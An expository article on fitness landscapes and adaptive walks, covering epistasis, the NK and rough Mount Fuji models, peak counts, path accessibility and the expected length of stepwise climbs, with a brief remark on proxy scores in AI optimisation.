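# Fitness landscape ruggedness and when stepwise selection gains accumulate

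## What a fitness landscape is and how a stepwise search climbs it

A fitness landscape describes a search problem using a set of candidates, a rule that determines which candidates are neighbours, and a score (the fitness) for each candidate. The idea comes from evolutionary biology, where the candidates are genotypes, two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other, and fitness measures reproductive success. Computer scientists apply the same description to programs, timetables or circuit designs. A stepwise search climbs the landscape by making a small change to a candidate, keeping the change if the score rises, and repeating. Some climbs go very far and others end after a few steps, depending mostly on how the scores of neighbouring candidates relate to one another.

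The American geneticist Sewall Wright drew the fitness landscape in 1932 for a talk at the International Congress of Genetics in Ithaca, New York. He had published a long mathematical theory of evolution the year before and, as Dietrich and Skipper recount in *A Shifting Terrain* (2012), he needed a version that general biologists could follow. He drew a network, in which each node stood for a combination of genes and each line for a single genetic change, and a contour map with peaks of high fitness and valleys of low fitness. The contour map became famous, but the network is more accurate because the space of gene combinations has thousands of dimensions and the map has only two. Wright put the number of possible combinations at around $10^{1000}$.

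Ronald Fisher, the other leading theorist of the day, doubted that the landscape had many separate peaks. He wrote to Wright in 1931 that stable peaks should become rarer as the number of dimensions grows, presumably because a peak must be higher than its surroundings in every direction. He expected something closer to a single summit with ridges leading up to it. Wright expected a "very humpy" surface, because mutations that are harmful on their own can work well together. So they disagreed about how mutations interact, which nobody at the time could measure on any scale.

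### Neighbours, optima and basins

The set of candidates is $X$, the neighbours of a candidate $x$ are $N(x)$, and its score is $f(x)$. In the standard textbook case, the candidates are strings of $L$ binary digits, and neighbours differ in exactly one digit. There are then $2^L$ candidates with $L$ neighbours each. For $L = 100$, there are about $10^{30}$ candidates, far too many to try, but each has only 100 neighbours.

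A candidate's neighbourhood depends on the search as well as the problem, because the mutation operator (the procedure that turns a parent into a changed offspring) determines which candidates are one step away. The same candidates with the same scores therefore form a different landscape under a different operator. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, account for this by giving every pair of genotypes a probability that the first mutates into the second.

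A local optimum, or peak, is a candidate $x$ that no neighbour beats, meaning $f(x) \geq f(y)$ for every $y$ in $N(x)$. A global optimum satisfies the same inequality for every $y$ in $X$. A plateau is a connected set of candidates with equal scores. Under the definition of a peak above, a candidate in the middle of a plateau counts as one even if a candidate at the plateau's edge has a higher-scoring neighbour. *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability* deals with landscapes where ties are common because different DNA sequences encode the same protein, so it treats a whole plateau as one peak if everything bordering it is lower.

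In computer science, hill climbing is a search that moves only to better neighbours. Steepest ascent tests all the neighbours and takes the best, while other versions take the first improvement they find. The biological counterpart is the adaptive walk, a sequence of single steps to fitter neighbours that ends at a local optimum. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017) explain in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* that a real population behaves like this when mutations are rare and selection is strong. Nearly every individual then has the same genotype, and the population moves as a single point each time a fitter mutant takes over. An evolutionary algorithm is less strictly defined. It keeps one or more candidates, makes changed copies and selects among them by score. Many such programs accept ties, and some make several changes at once, which can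 get them past points where a plain hill climber would stop.

The basin of attraction of an optimum is the set of starting points from which the climb ends at that optimum. Under steepest ascent without ties, each starting point belongs to exactly one basin. If the search picks among improvements at random, the same starting point can lead to different optima, so basin membership becomes probabilistic.

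### How two changes interact

Whether a landscape has more than one peak depends on epistasis, where the effect of one change depends on which other changes are already present. *The Influence of Higher-Order Epistasis on Biological Fitness Landscape Topography* illustrates this with pairs of disabled genes. Disabling two genes in the same biochemical pathway can do much less damage than expected from their separate effects, because losing either one already breaks the pathway. The damage can be much greater than expected if the two genes back each other up.

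The fitness landscape for two changes, A and B, consists of four scores, one for each combination. In the table below, the first digit shows whether A is present and the second whether B is, so 10 means A alone.

| Kind of epistasis | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 | Effect of adding A (without B / with B) | Effect of adding B (without A / with A) | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | +1 / +1 | +2 / +2 | 11 |
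| Magnitude | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | +2 / +1 | +3 / +2 | 11 |
| Simple sign | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 / +1 | +1 / +3 | 11 |
| Reciprocal sign | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 / +2 | −1 / +3 | 00 and 11 |

The usual measure of the interaction is $\varepsilon = f(11) - f(10) - f(01) + f(00)$, which is 0, −1, +2 and +4 in the four rows. A large $\varepsilon$ doesn't necessarily block a climb, since scores of 1, 2, 3 and 100 give $\varepsilon = 96$ and leave both routes to the top open. The size of $\varepsilon$ also depends on the scale. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give $\varepsilon = 2$, but their logarithms give $\varepsilon = 0$. The sign of each change's effect determines where a climb can go, and any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves that sign unchanged.

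In the magnitude row, each change helps in either background, but by different amounts. This row happens to show diminishing returns, where a change helps less when added to a fitter background. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, note that this kind of epistasis need not produce extra peaks, and it produces none in this row.

Simple sign epistasis closes one of the two routes from 00 to 11. The search has to add B first, because adding A alone lowers the score. Simple sign epistasis also lets a search that starts at 10 take a detour. Instead of stepping straight to 11, the search can drop A, add B and then add A back, and the score rises at every step (1, 2, 3, 4). Ribeca, Castro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* that uphill paths which undo an earlier change exist exactly when simple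 sign epistasis does. These detours take more steps but don't trap the search. A landscape with simple sign epistasis and no reciprocal sign epistasis has a single peak, and every genotype has an uphill path to it.

In the reciprocal row, a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck at 00, which scores 3, because the two neighbours score 1 and 2. The global optimum, 11, scores 4 but is two steps away. The outcome therefore depends on where the search starts. Under steepest ascent, a search at 10 or 01 moves to 11, so the basin of 00 contains only 00. If the search chooses randomly among improvements, it can also move from 10 or 01 to 00 and stay there.

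Streptomycin resistance in *Escherichia coli* looks like a real case of this. Weinreich, Watson and Chao (2005), in *Sign Epistasis and Genetic Constraint on Evolutionary Trajectories*, describe resistance mutations that slow protein synthesis, which puts the bacteria at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. A second mutation elsewhere can compensate. Experimenters put many of these second mutations into ordinary, drug-sensitive bacteria and found them harmful there. If the reciprocal row is the right model, a resistant strain with its second mutation will not simply evolve back once the drug is gone, because losing either mutation alone makes it worse off. *Reciprocal sign epistasis between frequently experimentally evolved adaptive mutations* reports the opposite pattern in yeast. Mutations in the genes *MTH1* and *HXT6/HXT7* each helped alone but were harmful together, so the two peaks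 were the single mutants and the mutations stayed mutually exclusive throughout the experiment.

### From two changes to many

Weinreich and colleagues prove that a similar rule holds for longer genotypes. Suppose a landscape has no sign epistasis, so that at each site one version is better whatever the rest of the genotype looks like. The genotype with the better version at every site is then the only peak. Any candidate that differs from it at $d$ sites has $d$ improving neighbours, each of which corrects one of those sites. The climb therefore reaches the peak in exactly $d$ steps and can correct the sites in any of $d!$ orders. If the landscape has any sign epistasis, at least one of those shortest routes, from some starting point, can no longer be followed by improving steps alone.

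A landscape can have multiple peaks only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis, the stronger kind. *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions* (Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova, 2022) counts reciprocal squares, which are sets of four genotypes like those in the last row of the table. It shows that, in a landscape of binary strings without ties, the number of these squares is at least the number of peaks minus one, so ten peaks require at least nine squares.

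The converse is false. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) points out that a third site can provide a way around the valley. If we add a change C to the reciprocal row so that the four combinations score 5, 6, 7 and 8 with C present, the original square is still reciprocal, but 00 is no longer a peak. The search adds C, then B, then A, and ends at 8. Fisher's objection is therefore partly sound, because each extra direction is another chance of escape, and a valley found by studying two sites may not block the search in the full space. How much this helps depends on the landscape, since extra sites can also bring extra interactions (the NK model makes that trade-off adjustable).

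### Climbing compared with drawing at random

Gains accumulate only if each new position has an improving neighbour. One improving step doesn't guarantee another, because each step can change whether the remaining steps raise or lower fitness, which is called sign epistasis. If a landscape has no sign epistasis, every position below the summit has an improving neighbour. Otherwise, a search can take fifty improving steps in a row and then get stuck below the summit.

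Best-of-n sampling has no such condition. It draws $n$ candidates independently and keeps the one with the highest score, so no draw builds on another. For example, the candidates might be strings of 100 binary digits, scored by their number of ones. A random string scores about 50, the best of a million random strings scores about 74, and reaching 100 takes around $10^{30}$ draws on average. A stepwise search that starts from a string scoring 50, flips one randomly chosen digit at a time, and keeps the flip if the score goes up reaches 100 after about 450 trials on average. It is faster because it tries each flip on the best string found so far, while the sampler keeps drawing new strings that average 50.

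That advantage depends entirely on neighbours having similar scores. If each string instead gets a random score unrelated to its neighbours' scores, a neighbour of a good string is no more likely to score well than any other string. The climb soon reaches a string whose 100 neighbours all score worse, and it stops. The sampler cannot get stuck this way, but it does slow down, because the $n$th draw has only a $1/n$ chance of beating all the earlier ones. A million draws produce about 14 new records on average.

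Both kinds of search matter in AI, where developers often optimise a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for the quality they actually want. The score can come from a reward model, a neural network trained, usually on human comparisons, to score outputs. It can also come from a program evaluator, code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. The candidates are then texts or programs, and a candidate's neighbours are the revisions the search can produce from it in one step. The shape of the scoring function determines how far a stepwise search can raise the score. The quality developers want forms a second landscape over the same candidates, and a step that raises the score can lower that quality.

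### Four ways a climb fails

A score curve can go flat for several reasons, which look much the same on the curve but need different remedies. The simplest is that the search has reached a peak, where every neighbour is worse and further trials of the same kind are wasted. Confirming a peak requires testing every neighbour. For a string of 100 digits that means 100 evaluations, but for a living organism Weinreich and colleagues call it technically nearly impossible. The evidence is usually indirect. In one experiment that they review, five populations descended from one clone of the virus φ6 all gained fitness, while five descended from a closely related clone never reached the same level. Five failures out of five are unlikely to be bad luck, but there could still be an improvement too rare to have arisen in any of the five.

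On a plateau, no neighbour is better but some are equally good. A search that rejects ties stops there, as it would on a peak, but one that accepts them can move among equally good points and may reach one with a better neighbour. Plateaus are easy to create by accident. For example, an evaluator that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives the same score to a program with one small bug and a program that does nothing.

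When a search keeps finding improvements but each adds less than the one before, the total gain may or may not have a limit. If every gain is half the previous one, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If the gains instead fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any limit, although after a million steps it is only about 14 times the first gain. Either way, the gains eventually become smaller than the error in measuring the score, and from then on the search can't distinguish an improvement from noise.

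In the fourth case the gains never stop but come too slowly to be useful. Improving neighbours may be rare. If one in a billion is better, a search that tries them at random needs about a billion evaluations for each step. Or the path may be too long. Suppose the only uphill path doubles in length with every two sites added to the string. With 100 sites it has about $10^{15}$ steps, which take about 36 years at a million steps a second. With 200 sites it takes about $4 \times 10^{16}$ years at the same rate, even though every position along the way has an improving neighbour.

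## The NK model: ruggedness set by a single parameter

Most landscapes have too many candidates to score one by one, so theorists often study random landscapes whose ruggedness they can choose in advance. The best-known family is the NK model, which the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues proposed in the late 1980s. $N$ is the length of the string (written $L$ above), and $K$ is the number of other sites that affect how much each site contributes to fitness. The landscape is a single smooth hill at $K = 0$ and becomes completely random at $K = N-1$, where each string's fitness is independent of every other's.

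The fitness of a string $x$ is the average of $N$ contributions, one per site:

$$F(x) = \frac{f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_N(x)}{N}$$

The contribution $f_i(x)$ depends only on the digit at site $i$ and the digits at its $K$ partners, the other sites that affect it. A site and its partners together have $2^{K+1}$ possible settings. The modeller draws a random number for each setting, usually from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and keeps those numbers fixed.

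### A worked example

In an example with $N = 3$ and $K = 1$, each site's partner is the next site along, and site 3's partner is site 1. Each site then needs four random numbers.

| Setting of site, partner | Site 1 (partner 2) | Site 2 (partner 3) | Site 3 (partner 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

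The fitness of any string follows by looking up one number per column and taking the average.

| String | Contributions | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.67 | none (peak) |
| 001 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.37 | 000, 011, 101 |
| 010 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.30 | 000, 011, 110 |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.43 | 111 |
| 100 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.50 | 000 |
| 101 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.40 | 100, 111 |
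| 110 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.47 | 100, 111 |
| 111 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 | none (peak) |

The landscape has two peaks, and steepest ascent ends at the lower one from half of the eight starting points. Site 1 contributes most when site 2 is 1, but site 2 contributes most when it is 0. No string can meet both conditions, so the best string scores 0.80 rather than the 0.83 that the three largest contributions would give. Larger values of $K$ add more conflicts of this kind.

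### No partners, or all of them

With $K = 0$, each site has two possible contributions, and no other site affects them. The string with the larger contribution at every site is the only peak.

With $K = N-1$, every contribution depends on the whole string, so flipping any digit replaces all $N$ contributions. The fitnesses of different strings are then independent draws from the same distribution. A string is a peak if its fitness is the highest of $N+1$ values, its own and those of its $N$ neighbours. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is $1/(N+1)$. The expected number of peaks is $2^N/(N+1)$, or about 49,900 for $N = 20$. Theorists call this the "house of cards" landscape because a single mutation undoes the gains from earlier ones.

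Hwang and colleagues use such counts to revisit the dispute between Fisher and Wright, and conclude that both were right in a sense. Peaks become rarer as dimensions are added, as Fisher thought. On the house-of-cards landscape, 1 in 21 strings is a peak at $N = 20$ and 1 in 101 at $N = 100$. But the number of strings grows so much faster that the landscape still has about $10^{28}$ peaks at $N = 100$.

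### In between

Flipping one random digit replaces $K+1$ of the $N$ contributions on average, and the new ones average 0.5. A string with fitness $f$ therefore has neighbours whose average fitness is

$$\left(1 - \frac{K+1}{N}\right) f + \frac{K+1}{N} \times 0.5$$

The factor in brackets is the correlation between parent and offspring fitness. If $N = 100$ and the parent has a fitness of 0.70, the average fitness of its neighbours is 0.69 at $K = 4$, 0.60 at $K = 49$ and 0.50 at $K = 99$.

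The correlation also falls with distance. After $d$ flips, a site's contribution stays the same only if none of the flips hit that site or any of its partners, so the correlation is $\binom{N-d}{K+1} / \binom{N}{K+1}$. For ten flips at $N = 100$, that is 0.58 at $K = 4$ and 0.0006 at $K = 49$.

The effect of ruggedness on a climb is easiest to see on a landscape small enough to score completely. Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007), in *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?*, used one with $N = 20$ and $K = 15$ and ran a hill climber from each of its roughly one million strings. Climbs from low starting points ended at 0.667 on average, while the best string scored 0.792.

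Stepwise selection works much better when $K$ is small. In Kauffman's simulations, which Drossel (2001) reviews in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, the highest peaks lay close together when $K$ was small, and at $K = 2$ they also had the largest basins of attraction. As $K$ increased, the basins shrank and the highest peaks became lower and farther apart.

As $N$ grows with $K$ close to $N$, the fitness of a typical peak falls toward the landscape's mean, which Kauffman called the "complexity catastrophe". Each fitness is then an average of $N$ independent numbers, with mean 1/2 and variance $1/(12N)$, so fitnesses cluster more tightly around 1/2 as $N$ grows. A typical peak is the best of $N+1$ such values, which puts it about $\sqrt{\ln(N+1)/(6N)}$ above the mean. By this formula, which runs slightly high for short strings, a typical peak has fitness 0.59 at $N = 100$, 0.53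 at $N = 1{,}000$ and 0.51 at $N = 10{,}000$. With $K = 0$, each site at the peak contributes the larger of two uniform random numbers, which averages 2/3, so the peak stays near 0.67 however long the string is.

The same decline occurs if $K$ is any fixed fraction of $N$. Kauffman concluded that selection can pull organisms only slightly away from typical genotypes unless $K$ stays small, and that much of the order in biology must come from self-organisation. Drossel doubts this because real landscapes may be much less rugged and a string of interchangeable digits represents a genome poorly. The arithmetic is sound, but whether it applies to organisms depends on how $K$ grows with $N$ in real genomes, which the model does not specify.

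### Which sites are partners

Hwang and colleagues show that the number of peaks can differ enormously at the same $N$ and $K$, depending on how each site's partners are chosen. Kauffman thought this choice hardly mattered. His simulations gave climbs of much the same length whether the partners were nearest neighbours or random sites, and the correlation formula above is the same for either choice.

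The easiest case to count has the string cut into separate blocks of $K+1$ sites, with every site in a block a partner of all the others. Each block is then a small house-of-cards landscape with an expected $2^{K+1}/(K+2)$ peaks. Any combination of block peaks is a peak of the whole string, so the counts multiply:

$$\left(\frac{2^{K+1}}{K+2}\right)^{N/(K+1)}$$

For $N = 100$ and $K = 4$, this gives $5.33^{20}$, or about $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ peaks. Random partners give fewer peaks, and their counts are close to those of a version of the model that Hwang and colleagues can solve, in which every possible group of $K+1$ sites contributes to fitness. The formula for that version gives about one-fiftieth as many peaks as blocks do at this size. Partners adjacent on a ring behave like blocks when $K$ is large.

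A star arrangement has even fewer peaks. In it, $K$ hub sites are partners of every other site, and the other sites don't interact with each other. Once the hubs are set, each remaining site has one better value regardless of the rest. Each hub setting therefore allows at most one peak, so there are at most $2^K$ in total. With $K = 4$, the maximum is 16 peaks, however long the string is.

The choice of partners also affects accessible paths, which are sequences of single steps that each raise fitness. In the worked example, fitness rises when sites 2 and 3 become equal and falls when they become different, whatever the value of site 1. A climb can therefore change one of them but never both, so no accessible path leads from 100 to 011. Every pair of partners has some chance of blocking paths in this way, and longer strings have more pairs that can do so independently of one another. Hwang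 and colleagues use this to prove that, for a fixed $K$ above 0 and block, adjacent or random partners, the chance that any accessible path joins two strings that differ at every site falls exponentially with $N$.

Earlier simulations had suggested the opposite for adjacent and random partners. When $K$ was large enough, longer strings were more likely to have a direct uphill route to the global peak. Hwang and colleagues attributed this to the simulated strings being too short to contain locked pairs, which are very rare at larger $K$. The theorem concerns the limit of long strings, so the choice of partners can still determine whether a route exists at the lengths people actually simulate.

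The number of peaks is a poor guide to accessibility. On the house-of-cards landscape, there are $N!$ shortest routes from the opposite string to the global peak, and each has a $1/N!$ chance of being uphill at every step, so the expected number of accessible routes is exactly one. Yet the chance that a landscape has any accessible route is only about $\ln N / N$ for large $N$, or roughly 5% at $N = 100$, because the few landscapes that have routes tend to have many. On NK landscapes with fixed $K$, this chance falls exponentially with $N$, which is much faster. For long enough strings, a house-of-cards landscape is therefore more likely to have an uphill route than a fixed-$K$ landscape, even though it has more peaks.

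### Near the top when K grows with N

The complexity catastrophe is a fall in the height of the peaks that a climb from a random string is likely to find. In *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, Chen and Tang (2025) prove that the global peak does not fall when $K$ is a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of $N$. They use adjacent partners and draw the contributions from a standard normal distribution, so an average string scores 0. As $N$ grows, the highest fitness approaches $\sqrt{2 \ln 2}$, or about 1.18, for every $\alpha$ above 0.

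Exponentially many strings also have close to the maximum fitness, and they include an exponentially large set in which any two strings differ at about half their sites. When $\alpha$ exceeds $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.17), these strings are isolated. At $\alpha = 0.5$, for instance, two different strings that both score above 88% of the maximum almost certainly share none of their $N$ contributions. Neighbours share about half, so they can't both score above 88%. Every string above 88% is therefore a peak, and a search that reaches one has to lose a good deal of fitness to reach another.

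When $\alpha$ is small, however, Chen and Tang show that two near-best strings can be joined by copying one into the other a stretch at a time, in ten or more stages, with only a small loss of fitness. For strings within 0.1 of the maximum, their result requires $K$ to be under about 1.7% of $N$. Each stage changes many sites at once, so this is not an accessible path in the sense above, but the result does fit Kauffman's picture of high peaks lying close together when $K$ is small.

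### A slope plus noise

The rough Mount Fuji model is a simpler way to mix a trend with ruggedness. It adds an additive landscape, like the NK model at $K = 0$, to a house-of-cards landscape. In the plainest version, fitness falls by a constant $c$ for each step away from a reference string $x^*$, and every string also gets an independent random number $\xi(x)$:

$$F(x) = -c\, d(x, x^*) + \xi(x)$$

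Here $d$ is the number of sites at which the two strings differ. A string at distance $d$ has $d$ neighbours closer to the reference, each with a fitness advantage of $c$ before noise is added, so it can be a peak only if its random number exceeds each of theirs by more than $c$. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, with $N = 20$ and $c = 0.5$, a string ten steps from the reference has about a 1 in 22,500 chance of being a peak, compared with 1 in 21 when fitness is pure noise. The expected number of peaks across the landscape drops from about 49,900 to about 240. It falls to 1.15 at $c = 0.9$, and from $c = 1$ upwards there is always exactly one peak.

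A modest slope removes most of the peaks that noise creates. How steep it has to be depends on the extremes of the noise. Hwang and colleagues identify this dependence as a marked difference from the NK model. A steep enough slope removes every peak that uniform noise creates, because the noise is bounded. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so an occasional extreme value can create a peak on any slope.

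### Why several peaks need reciprocal sign epistasis

Poelwijk and colleagues proved in 2011 the rule given earlier, that a landscape without ties can have several peaks only if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis. The proof, which Saona and colleagues retell, uses the route between two peaks whose lowest point is highest. In the worked example, that route is 000, 100, 110, 111, and its lowest point is 110, with a fitness of 0.47. Its neighbors on the route, 100 and 111, are both fitter. These three strings are corners of a square whose fourth corner is 101. If 101 were fitter than 110, a route through 101 would have a higher low point, which contradicts the choice of route. So 101 must be less fit than 110 (its fitness is 0.40), and 100 and 111 are each fitter than both of the other corners, which is reciprocal sign epistasis. The same argument works for any two peaks.

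It also explains the minimum number of reciprocal squares given earlier. If we draw a line from every string that isn't a peak to its fittest neighbour, following the lines uphill always leads to a peak, so the lines sort the strings into one group per peak. We then draw a line between the two high corners of every reciprocal square. Saona and colleagues show, again by looking at lowest points, that these extra lines connect all the groups. Connecting $p$ groups takes at least $p-1$ lines, so a landscape with $p$ peaks has at least $p-1$ reciprocal squares. The worked example has two peaks and two squares, one more than the minimum.

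Reciprocal sign epistasis does not guarantee a second peak, because a third site can offer a way round the valley. A pair that is locked in every background, like sites 2 and 3 above, does guarantee one, because the best string with each of the two favoured settings has no fitter neighbour. Crona and colleagues showed in 2013 that a landscape also has at least two peaks if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis and no other sign epistasis. But *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) reports that no sufficient condition is known for a general number of peaks. According to the same review, Ivankov and Zorin showed in 2026 that a landscape with neutral mutations can have several peaks without any sign epistasis between single mutations, although a reciprocal pattern must still appear when several mutations are treated as one change.

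Counting reciprocal squares therefore gives an upper limit on the number of peaks, but often a poor estimate of it. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) gives an equation relating the number of reciprocal squares to the number of peaks in unstructured landscapes, where no group of sites interacts in a special way. When some sites matter much more than others, landscapes with nearly the same share of reciprocal squares can have very different numbers of peaks.

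## How many steps a climb takes before it reaches a peak

On a house-of-cards landscape with 100 sites, one string in 101 is a peak, so a random search would visit about 100 strings before finding one. A climb usually reaches a peak within about five steps, because each step takes it to a fitter string and fitter strings are more likely to be peaks. The length of a climb depends on how quickly it runs out of fitter neighbours. Theorists have calculated this length exactly for uncorrelated landscapes, but it changes a great deal when neighbours have similar fitnesses.

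### The mutational landscape model

The population geneticist John Gillespie proposed the standard model in 1983, and H. Allen Orr developed it in 2002. In it, a population takes an adaptive walk on a house-of-cards landscape, so after each move it has $L$ neighbours, all with newly drawn fitnesses except the genotype it just left, which is less fit.

An adaptive walk describes a real population only if mutations are rare and selection is strong. In *Adaptive walks and extreme value theory*, Neidhart and Krug (2011) treat mutations as rare if $MU \ll 1$ and selection as strong if $M$ times the fitness difference is much larger than 1, where $M$ is the number of individuals and $U$ is the mutation rate.

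Even a beneficial mutation usually dies out by chance while it has few carriers. If its relative advantage $s$ is small, it takes over with probability of about $2s$, so a mutation with a 1% advantage fails 98 times out of 100. The chance that the population's next move is from genotype $i$ to a fitter neighbour $j$ is then proportional to the gain:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{F_j - F_i}{\sum_{k:\,F_k > F_i} (F_k - F_i)}$$

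For example, if three neighbours are fitter by 1%, 2% and 5%, their chances of being next are 1/8, 1/4 and 5/8.

### Why the length grows as a logarithm

Two simpler rules are useful for comparison. A greedy walk is the same as steepest ascent, and a random adaptive walk picks each fitter neighbour with equal probability.

As $L$ grows, the average length of the greedy walk approaches $e - 1$, or only about 1.72 steps. The first step goes to the best of $L$ neighbours. The walk takes a second step only if the best of the next $L$ is better still, and the chance of this is 1/2 because the two sets are the same size. A third step requires three successive bests to come in increasing order, which has a chance of 1/6. In general, the walk takes at least $\ell$ steps with probability $1/\ell!$, and summing these probabilities gives the average length, $1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + \dots = e - 1$.

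A random adaptive walk moves to one of its fitter neighbours at random. If there are 1,000 of them, about half of the others are fitter than the one it picks. The number of fitter neighbours is nearly the same in the new neighbourhood. Neidhart and Krug note that a genotype ranked $j$th among its old neighbours ranks $(j+1)$th among its new ones on average, with a spread of about $\sqrt{j}$. Each step therefore multiplies the number of fitter neighbours by a random factor between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of that factor averages −1, so a walk that starts with $n$ fitter neighbours takes about $\ln n + 1.1$ steps.

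When a walk starts from the least fit genotype, $n = L$ and the average length is 8.0 steps for $L = 1{,}000$. A walk from a randomly chosen genotype is one step shorter on average, at 7.0.

Selection-weighted walks, which follow the formula for $P_{ij}$, favour large gains and so run out of improvements sooner. Suppose fitnesses have an exponential tail, so each extra unit of fitness divides the number of fitter genotypes by $e$. A uniformly chosen improvement gains one unit on average. Weighting the choice by gain raises the average to two, so the natural logarithm of the number of fitter neighbours falls by 2 per step on average. The walk takes about $\frac{1}{2}\ln n + 1.2$ steps, or 4.7 for $n = 1{,}000$.

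Gillespie simplified the calculation by keeping the same neighbours for the whole walk. His version gives $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/(n-1)) + \frac{1}{2}$ steps, which is 4.2 at $n = 1{,}000$. Orr's simulations, which drew new neighbours after each step, gave about 0.44 of a step more.

The starting point therefore matters very little. Doubling the number of fitter neighbours at the start adds only 0.35 of a step to a selection-weighted walk with an exponential tail.

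### The tail of the fitness distribution

The coefficient of 1/2 depends on how the fitness distribution behaves at its upper end. Extreme value theory sorts upper tails by a number $\kappa$. It is negative if there is a maximum possible fitness (−1 for a uniform distribution). It is zero for unbounded distributions that fall off faster than any power, such as the exponential and the normal. It is positive for power laws, where the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $x^{-1/\kappa}$. Neidhart and Krug found that

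$$\ell \approx \beta \ln n, \qquad \beta = \frac{1-\kappa}{2-\kappa} \quad \text{for } \kappa \leq 1$$

They derived this with Gillespie's fixed neighbourhood. They then simulated walks with new neighbours at every step, using 4,000 neighbours and starting ranks from 4 to 2,048, and the slopes matched. Seetharaman and Jain (2014), in *Length of adaptive walk on uncorrelated and correlated fitness landscapes*, extended the formula to any starting fitness and fitted the constants by simulation at $L = 1{,}000$. The table gives average lengths for walks that start from the lowest fitness.

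| Rule | Average length for large $L$ | At $L = 1{,}000$ | Fitness distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $e - 1$ | 1.7 | any continuous one |
| Random | $\ln L + 1.10$ | 8.0 | any continuous one |
| Selection-weighted | $\frac{2}{3}\ln L + 1.15$ | 5.8 | uniform ($\kappa = -1$) |
| Selection-weighted | $\frac{1}{2}\ln L + 1.21$ | 4.7 | exponential ($\kappa = 0$) |
| Selection-weighted | $\frac{1}{4}\ln L + 1.55$ | 3.3 | power law ($\kappa = 2/3$) |

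The lengths of greedy and random walks depend only on the order of the fitnesses, so they are the same for every continuous distribution. The selection-weighted walk lies between them. When $\kappa$ is very negative, all improvements give about the same gain, so the choice is effectively random. When $\kappa$ reaches 1, the mean of the distribution becomes infinite, one neighbour's gain is much larger than all the others, and the walk becomes greedy.

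The power-law row may not describe real populations well, because it assumes that a mutant's chance of taking over stays proportional to its gain, even though that chance can't exceed 1. A more accurate formula is $1 - e^{-2s}$, which makes mutants with advantages of 5 and 50 both almost certain to spread once they appear. With power-law tails, Seetharaman and Jain report relative gains as large as a hundred in a single step. When they ran simulations with this formula, power-law walks became longer as $\kappa$ rose, the reverse of the trend in the table, and walks with exponential-type tails were the shortest. The rows for uniform and exponential fitnesses are much more reliable because the gains there are usually small.

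### How high the walks end

Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, compared the rules by the fitness they reach. On a house-of-cards landscape with fitnesses uniform between 0 and 1, a greedy walk ends $0.40/L$ below 1 on average, and a random adaptive walk ends $0.62/L$ below. Both end higher than an average peak, which is about $1/L$ below 1. Nowak and Krug also simulated a "reluctant" walk, which always takes the smallest available improvement. It took $L/2$ steps, or 500 at $L = 1{,}000$, and ended at an average peak, so the longest of the three walks reached the lowest fitness.

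Climbing is still not a good strategy here. A greedy walk evaluates all $L$ neighbours of every genotype it visits, including the last, so it needs $eL$ evaluations on average, or 2,718 for $L = 1{,}000$. Best-of-n sampling with 2,718 draws has an average shortfall of $0.37/L$, slightly less than the greedy walk's.

These lengths count only accepted changes. A search that tests one random neighbour at a time makes far more trials than steps, and many of those trials come during the last few steps, when few neighbours are fitter. In *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes*, Trujillo, Banse and Beslon (2021) ran 100 climbs of 200,000 trials each on an NK landscape with $N = 50$ and $K = 20$. With single-digit flips, every climb made its last improvement within the first 1,000 trials.

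### Longer walks on correlated landscapes

With no epistasis, a climb takes one step for each site that needs correcting, whichever rule it follows. From a random start, that is about $L/2$ steps, as Verel and colleagues note.

The block version of the NK model lies between this case and the house of cards. Because the blocks don't interact, a walk on the whole string is a set of separate walks, one in each block, and their lengths add up. For blocks of $b = K+1$ sites, the random rule gives about

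$$\frac{L}{b}\,(\ln b + 0.1)$$

steps from a random start, provided $b$ isn't very small. With $L = 1{,}000$, that is 240 steps for blocks of 10 sites, 47 for blocks of 100, and 7 for a single block of 1,000. Blocks of one site, which are the additive case, give 500. Even moderate correlation therefore turns a climb of a few steps into one of hundreds.

Nowak and Krug simulated other choices of partners at $L = 256$. Random partners gave the longest walks and the highest end points, blocks gave the shortest and lowest, and adjacent partners fell in between. This agrees with the peak counts for the same arrangements, since walks last longer when fewer peaks can stop them.

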